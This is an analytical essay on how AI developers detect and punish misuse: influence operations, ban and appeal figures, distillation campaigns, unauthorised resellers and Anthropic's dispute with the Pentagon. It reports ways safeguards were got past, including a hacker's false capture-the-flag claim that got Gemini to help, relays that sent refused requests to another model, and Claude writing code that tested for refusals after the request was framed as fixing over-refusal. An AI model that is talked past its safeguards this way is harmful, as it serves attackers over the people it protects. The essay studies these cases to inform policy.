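Between February 2024, when it started publishing threat reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Its 2026 reports are mostly about influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. The community's website carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The campaign apparently reached few people.

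The operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reached many more people. Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the think tank's local staff seem not to have known whom they worked for. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators also said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one such event prompted a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

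The operators used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told WXXI News that this shortcut helped get them caught. Generating fake material was only a small part of what they did with AI, so if they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI might have seen little more than a few odd images. The reports weren't fully reliable, since the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

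Threat reports are a skewed sample of misuse. They describe people whom the developer caught, and they probably over-represent those who were careless or who used the model for nearly everything. Anthropic says it picks its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse occur, but not of how common each kind is.

The bans in these reports often came late. CNA reports that an Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI announced the ban that same month. Anthropic's September report covers a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that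 the platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it. A cell in Yemen had used Claude Code to write guidance software and already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

Some violators return after they are caught. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes an influence operation of probable Russian origin that the company had disrupted before.

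In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that the company's Gemini model had refused to look for flaws in a system that a China-linked hacker had broken into. Gemini helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. GTG-1002 had also relied on a false claim that its hacking was legitimate.

In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. The models' stronger safeguards may well explain this. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for more than two weeks that month. Attackers therefore had much less time to misuse it, and Anthropic had less time to detect any misuse.

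### The ban and appeal figures

Anthropic has published counts of bans and appeals for four half-years. The first set appeared in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the second in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the other two in the January and July 2026 editions of the same page. The last column is calculated from the published numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
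|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic gives no reason on the page. It may have had more users or more automated sign-ups, or used stricter detection. In the first two editions, Anthropic named only usage policy violations as grounds for bans, and it later added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That change doesn't explain the rise, because the wider grounds already applied to the 1.45 million bans in the earlier period.

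The wider grounds make the totals hard to interpret. A Chinese student who signs up through a VPN adds as much to the count as a criminal who writes ransomware, and a person who opens 500 accounts by script adds 500. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, but it has published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. Anthropic banned at least 1.45 million accounts in those thirteen months. Even if the 832 are only part of its cyber bans, the hackers in the threat reports probably account for a tiny share of its bans.

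The jump in successful appeals is more worrying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed one in nine appealed bans, up from one in thirty in the previous period. Reviewers may have become more generous, or detection may have become less accurate as it expanded. The 42,000 reversals are only about 0.4 per cent of all bans, but 96 or 97 per cent of bans were never appealed. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number is probably well below that, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than the owner of 500 scripted accounts, but probably above 42,000, because some innocent people give up or move to a competitor.

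The child-safety figures have similar problems. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the next half-year, followed by 5,005 and then 15,079. The last figure counts reports instead of pieces of content, so it is not strictly comparable. Anthropic also added classifiers to detect new material alongside its hash matching, but they produced only 2,018 of the latest reports, compared with 12,614 from hash matching, so better detection of new images explains little of the increase. The figures can't show whether people uploaded more of this material or Anthropic checked more uploads.

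### Why a ban count cannot measure success

Even with perfect definitions, the count would not show how many violators the company missed, which is the number that matters most. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detection system flags 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

- Correct flags: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000

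The system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent users, yet about eleven in twelve of the accounts it flags belong to innocent users. If the developer banned every flagged account automatically, it would punish about 11 innocent customers for each malicious one. The same arithmetic applies to age prediction, but the imbalance is much greater here because serious attackers are much rarer than minors.

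Human review can weed out most of the false flags. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 10,900 flags would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large company could afford that, but the cost would rise if reviewers had to reconstruct a campaign like GTG-1002 from each flag. With zero data retention, they might have nothing to review. The developer could also raise the threshold for flagging. If that cut the false-flag rate to 0.01 per cent but also cut the detection rate to 60 per cent, there would be 1,000 false flags and 600 correct ones, and 400 attackers would go undetected instead of 100.

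Now suppose 5,000 accounts are malicious and the developer catches only 18 per cent of them. That again gives 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so a developer that misses 4,100 malicious accounts would publish the same figures as one that misses 100. A rise in the number of flagged accounts could also mean either better detection or more abuse.

A company can estimate what share of misuse it detects by having its own testers disguise misuse as ordinary work and measuring how much of it the system flags. It can also check its software against independent sources, such as tips from other platforms. If tips lead to 50 malicious accounts and the software had already flagged 10 of them, it probably catches about a fifth of accounts of that kind. This works only if the accounts found through tips aren't unusually easy or hard for the software to spot. Developers already receive such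 tips, as OpenAI did from WhatsApp, and could publish how many of the resulting accounts their software had already flagged.

False flags also tend to hit many people at once. In April 2026 the company Belo lost 60 or more accounts to a wrongful suspension, which would be a tiny share of the total in a table of bans and appeals. But suspending all of a business's accounts does much more harm than suspending the same number at random, because staff who rely on the model for daily work have no colleague who still has access. Developers could reduce this harm without weakening detection by restricting the suspicious account first and the whole organisation only after a person has reviewed the case. If the signs point to an attack in progress, they may have to act faster and accept more mistakes.

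### How independent assessors rate disclosure

Outsiders cannot audit bans, but they can assess how much a company discloses. The best-known assessment is an annual index in which a Stanford-led team scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and with what effects, a category that would include enforcement data.

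Secrecy grew less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. The 2025 edition added indicators on usage data and monitoring, and it assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A harder test and new entrants could lower the average even if no company had changed its behaviour. Participation also varied. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the index team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. The index scores disclosure, so IBM could score 95 and still be poor at catching misuse.

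In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. These policies are not about closing accounts, but the researchers' main criticism applies to usage policies too. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it difficult to determine whether a company has done what it promised. Anthropic's list of what it "may" do to a suspected violator gives it the same discretion, so no outsider could show that it had enforced the policy too little.

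Stelling and colleagues also gave seven of the 12 companies a score of zero on involving internal auditors. An auditor could check enforcement decisions that the public cannot. They could draw a random sample of bans and of accounts the system had cleared, read the evidence under confidentiality, and publish the error rates. Attackers would learn very little from these two percentages. Publishing the typical time between an account's first violation and its ban would be similarly safe, and would supply the figure missing from the description of GTG-1002.

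## How refused customers get access or find a substitute

A ban achieves little if the customer can open another account under a false name, buy the same model from a reseller, or switch to a model that does the job as well. While investigating the chikungunya grant application in May 2026, Anthropic found an online platform for life scientists that combined all three. The platform made requests from unsupported countries look as if they came from the United States, and its developers got their own access to Claude through resellers and invented identities. Requests that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model.

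Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then added a software test that failed if Claude received a biology request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

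Much of the work people do after evading restrictions this way is harmless. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Three developers and 24,000 accounts

The largest known evasion campaigns come from AI companies that want Claude's answers as training data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

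- MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models: over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on computer vision
- DeepSeek: over 150,000, on reasoning and on grading other answers

DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the traffic. A small number of exchanges can still be valuable if they capture something hard to produce otherwise, such as step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a marking scheme, and a developer can use such scores to reward a model for good answers during training.

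The three figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. If they lasted two months, each account averaged about 12 exchanges a day, fewer than many programmers would have in a morning.

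A reviewer who opened one of these accounts would therefore probably have seen a moderately active customer. The requests also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as thousands of honest customers might. The campaigns were recognizable because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

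The companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a reviewer would also have seen genuine requests. These networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

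Usage per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A volume limit might have caught some of these accounts, but a legitimate business running a chatbot can easily send more exchanges than that.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying data.

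### OpenAI's memo and the companies' replies

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had made a similar accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", including third-party services that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. It added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Taipei Times (2026).

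DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters, and none of the three companies had replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's allegations. Moonshot later denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to changes in the model's design. That denial covers only one model, so it leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's outputs.

### Larger campaigns in the summer

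By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for May to July: over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, over 23 million by Moonshot, 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days, and 3.4 million by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The total is about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Anthropic was still investing in detection, so it may have caught a larger share of the exchanges, but the February bans clearly had not ended the practice.

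Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that this let Anthropic attribute the activity to a single effort. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba was first reported on 25 June, but Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges includes some from July.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. Some of the exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies, so these customers' data went to a company they had not chosen.

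OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to obtain the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that over 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI then found a related cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed the core of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence for this. OpenAI did not disclose how many of the attempts succeeded.

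The last column of this table divides the companies' published figures.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude | about 24,000 | 16.55 million | weeks to months | 690 |
| Alibaba on Claude | over 3,500 | over 151 million | May–July 2026 | 43,000 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 56 |
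| Zhipu on Claude, one extraction method | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 2,800 |
| Campaign on OpenAI's models | over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 4 |

An alarm set at 1,000 requests per account would have missed two of these campaigns almost entirely, and probably much of a third. It would have flagged Alibaba's accounts, but it would also have falsely flagged every busy chatbot.

The US government backed the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six developers of campaigns that began in late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of the developers' strategy. At least one detail looks wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released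 GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### What resellers actually sell

Unauthorised resellers also serve ordinary customers who cannot get an account or find the official price too high. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in restricted regions without disclosing where they get it. The researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API. Of those, 21 used a shadow API. By searching the code-sharing site GitHub for the same services, the researchers eventually identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers.

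Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time of writing. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where developers restrict access.

The team then bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, 24 combinations in all. They sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In a trial where the researchers knew which model they were testing, this method was correct 96 per cent of the time. Eleven of the 24 appeared to supply a different model from the one advertised.

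The detailed results suggest that restricted models often do reach these buyers. Six of the eight models came from OpenAI and Google, which makes 18 combinations, and seven of them failed. In four of the seven, the answers matched another model from the same company, sometimes a newer or larger one. The other three looked like cheap open-weight substitutes. So in 15 of the 18 cases, the buyer apparently got a model from the right American company.

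Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but it scored about 37 per cent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent when accessed through Google. The researchers could not establish why the scores differed.

The sample is biased because it starts from academics who published their code. It cannot show how criminals or large companies buy access, or how big the market is. The three resellers were also chosen for their popularity, and the study did not test Claude.

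### Theft or normal practice

Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, since developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Some critics of the Chinese companies obscure this. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), for example, defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which would exclude most distillation.

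The Chinese side emphasises how common distillation is. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and reflected America's anxiety about losing its lead. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven developers it accused.

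American developers who object to distillation are also accused of hypocrisy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that these developers scraped the web for their own training data and may often have broken rules to do it. That weakens their complaint about other people using their text, but it doesn't excuse using false identities or forwarding customers' private data to a competitor.

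"Theft" may also be the wrong legal term, since Lemley and Henderson argue that copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs. Just Security's article calls it a novel question whether outputs collected in bulk can be trade secrets. It suggests that the American law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because it would address the fraudulent accounts. But prosecutors could rarely enforce a judgment against somebody in China.

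The copied model's abilities and refusals matter more for safety. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a company copying coding skill has no need to copy the refusals. Anthropic also argues that the danger multiplies if the developer releases the weights. But the campaigns mostly targeted general abilities such as coding and reasoning, and the published figures don't measure how much the campaigns added to anyone's ability to do harm.

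### What companies and Washington have done

By the time Anthropic published its February accusation, it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that distillers exploited most. It was also sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history and separated its models from one another more strictly, two changes that make hidden reasoning harder to extract.

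OpenAI closed a similar gap. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had shown the weakness in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that they could no longer exploit it after the companies acknowledged their findings. OpenAI shared its own findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These fixes protect the reasoning, which is probably the most valuable part of a model's output, but a distiller can still collect the final answers.

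The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less useful. This could badly hurt customers flagged by mistake, who would get worse answers without being told and would have no ban to appeal. A hospital or an engineering firm might act on those answers.

The US government has been slower to act than the developers. ASIS International reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of distillation campaigns in an April 2026 memo. House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would target the practice directly, but in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

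Just Security's article argues that such listings are needed because companies caught distilling currently face almost no consequences. It proposes export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by sanctions if they continue, and warns that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths. But the Commerce Department had already listed Zhipu in January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, and according to Anthropic, Zhipu was distilling Claude on a large scale eighteen months later.

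Congress has made more progress on hardware. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 the relevant leaders had agreed to attach three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP also welcomed the November rule on remote access to chips.

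### Switching to another model

A refused customer can look for another seller instead of lying. For example, Anthropic's ownership rule bars Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, but OpenAI and Google were selling to it legally in 2026.

If every American developer refused, the customer could still download an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. According to Just Security's article, Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023. Chinese models and open-weight models only partly overlap, however, so these figures do not show that the gap has shrunk.

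The lag between a restricted model's release and the arrival of a downloadable equivalent limits how long the restriction can be useful. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that can find a new class of software flaw, and sells it only to vetted defenders. A bank that uses the model needs five months to find and fix its flaws. If the lag is seven months, anyone can download an equivalent in August, two months after the bank has finished. If the lag is four months, the equivalent arrives in May and the bank is exposed for a month. If the developer had sold the model to everybody for the first two months before restricting it, the bank's attackers would have had it from the start.

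A refused customer who relies on open-weight models is always four to seven months behind the best closed models, because those have moved on each time open-weight models catch up. That lag could matter to a customer competing at the frontier, such as an army or a rival AI company. It would not matter to a romance scammer, because models good enough for the job came out long ago.

These estimates are also averages over particular tests. Kratsios warned in his memo that distilled models may appear to match the originals only on select benchmarks. If so, the lag would be longer on unusual or difficult work. The estimates also already include the effects of evasion. If copying from American models has cut the lag from six months to four, preventing it would give defenders two more months.

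### Whether bans strengthen Chinese developers

Opponents argue that bans push China to build what it can no longer buy. Events in 2024 lend some support to this. When OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers, Chinese AI companies immediately competed for its lost customers. A company that gains customers this way earns revenue and learns what they need. Over several years, that could produce stronger competitors than an open market would have.

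Anthropic, by contrast, argues that people are wrong to treat the rapid progress of Chinese developers as evidence that export controls have failed, because that progress depends to a significant extent on capabilities extracted from American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company called for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation.

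This argument is difficult to test because slow improvement in Chinese models can be taken as evidence that the controls work, and fast improvement as evidence of distillation and a reason for stricter controls. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors. To support its case, the company would need to show how much the copied outputs helped, and nobody has done so. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) criticizes the figures published since on the same grounds.

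Still, the companies' behaviour suggests that access is valuable to them. Alibaba is unlikely to have used false accounts for as many as three million exchanges a day if it could easily have produced the data itself. It also used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model design, so an effective ban would have denied it a research tool as well as training data.

Early evidence suggests a slowdown, though sales bans may not be the main cause. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, was behind schedule, and that one source thought the new chip rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

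Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese developers sooner, because those developers use copied outputs to refine existing models between major releases. Limits on computing power would strongly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. Analysts quoted in the same article expect Chinese developers to fall further behind before Huawei's chips fill part of the gap by 2027.

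Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. In the next year or two, an enforced ban probably slows Chinese developers by taking away data and tools they have worked hard to get. If they can evade the ban through a reseller, they keep most of their access, while their domestic competitors for ordinary customers still benefit from the official refusal. The longer-term effect depends on whether Chinese companies can replace American chips and training data at a reasonable cost, and the figures published so far provide very little evidence about that.

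## Refusing a government customer

When an American company refuses to serve a Chinese AI developer, the US government usually approves. Refusing the US government or an allied one is harder, because a state can keep its use of a product secret, change the laws its contracts refer to, and punish a supplier in ways that no private customer can.

### Facial recognition for American police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies said they would not provide facial recognition software to American police. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, its face-matching tool, and in 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments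 until a national law governed it. Researchers had found that such software misidentified women and people with darker skin more often than white men, and a false match could lead police to arrest the wrong person.

Congress never passed the law. Police forces kept buying from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview had collected billions of photographs of faces from the web, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. The refusals probably had very little effect on the police, since Microsoft said it had not been selling to them anyway.

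The refusals, then, mostly failed to deny police a capability. They did better at keeping the companies themselves from taking part, although the promises were narrower than they sounded. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had agreed to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included face matching. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its promise, which covered general-purpose products and mass surveillance.

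None of the three companies seems to have suffered for its decision. A city police department can't stop IBM from selling computers to banks.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier the company had published a review that found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

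Microsoft opened a second review after the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records but not the customer's files, which its privacy commitments barred them from accessing. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

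The Guardian reported that the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, left the Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Its intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this to the newspaper, so the data's current location is not publicly known.

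Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer, which few companies have done. But enforcement depended on sources inside the unit and the company talking to journalists. It ended Microsoft's involvement in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself, and Microsoft kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work. Freezing the data during the review might have achieved more, but it would also have locked an allied army out of its own intelligence files based on a newspaper story.

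### The Pentagon contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, concerned terms that both sides had worked under for some time. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which separates the undisputed facts from the arguments.

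American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one, as the exception for governments allows. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits, because it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's built-in monitor gave them.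 If an officer had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would have had to learn of it the way Microsoft did.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and add a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

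Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use while the second implies that the department needs it.

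Amodei publicly declined on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

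A *supply-chain-risk designation* is a US government finding that allows agencies to exclude a supplier's products from their contracts. Hegseth made two under different statutes, both dated 3 March. His chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days.

### What each side feared

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet power such weapons safely, given the harm a mistake would cause. He did not claim a right to choose military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

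The surveillance objection was different because Anthropic expected Claude to be good at surveillance. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location histories of a million phones. If an analyst needs ten minutes to work out where one owner worships and whom they meet, the whole set takes about 167,000 hours, more than 80 years of one person's working time. No agency would do that much work on people it doesn't suspect of anything. A model could do it quickly and cheaply, and a "lawful use" condition would not protect those people if their legal protection had depended on the work being impractical.

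The department mainly argued that elected officials and the officers under them make these decisions. MeriTalk reported that after an early court victory in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's argument that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to its use, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

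This argument has some merit, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will work, and unclear contract limits make disputes more likely at critical moments. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

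But the usual response to an unsuitable supplier is to stop buying from it, and nobody disputed that the department could do this. The lawsuits were about its decision to also forbid others to use Anthropic's products, and its reasons for doing so.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases, because Congress assigned review of the two statutes to different courts. The statutes also define the risk differently.

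| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it protects | The military's national security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies generally |
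| Reviewing court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down, 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

#### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation, but left the department free to change suppliers. Her final ruling on 27 August reached the same result on nearly every claim, though she rejected a separation-of-powers argument and cleared several agencies that had taken no relevant action.

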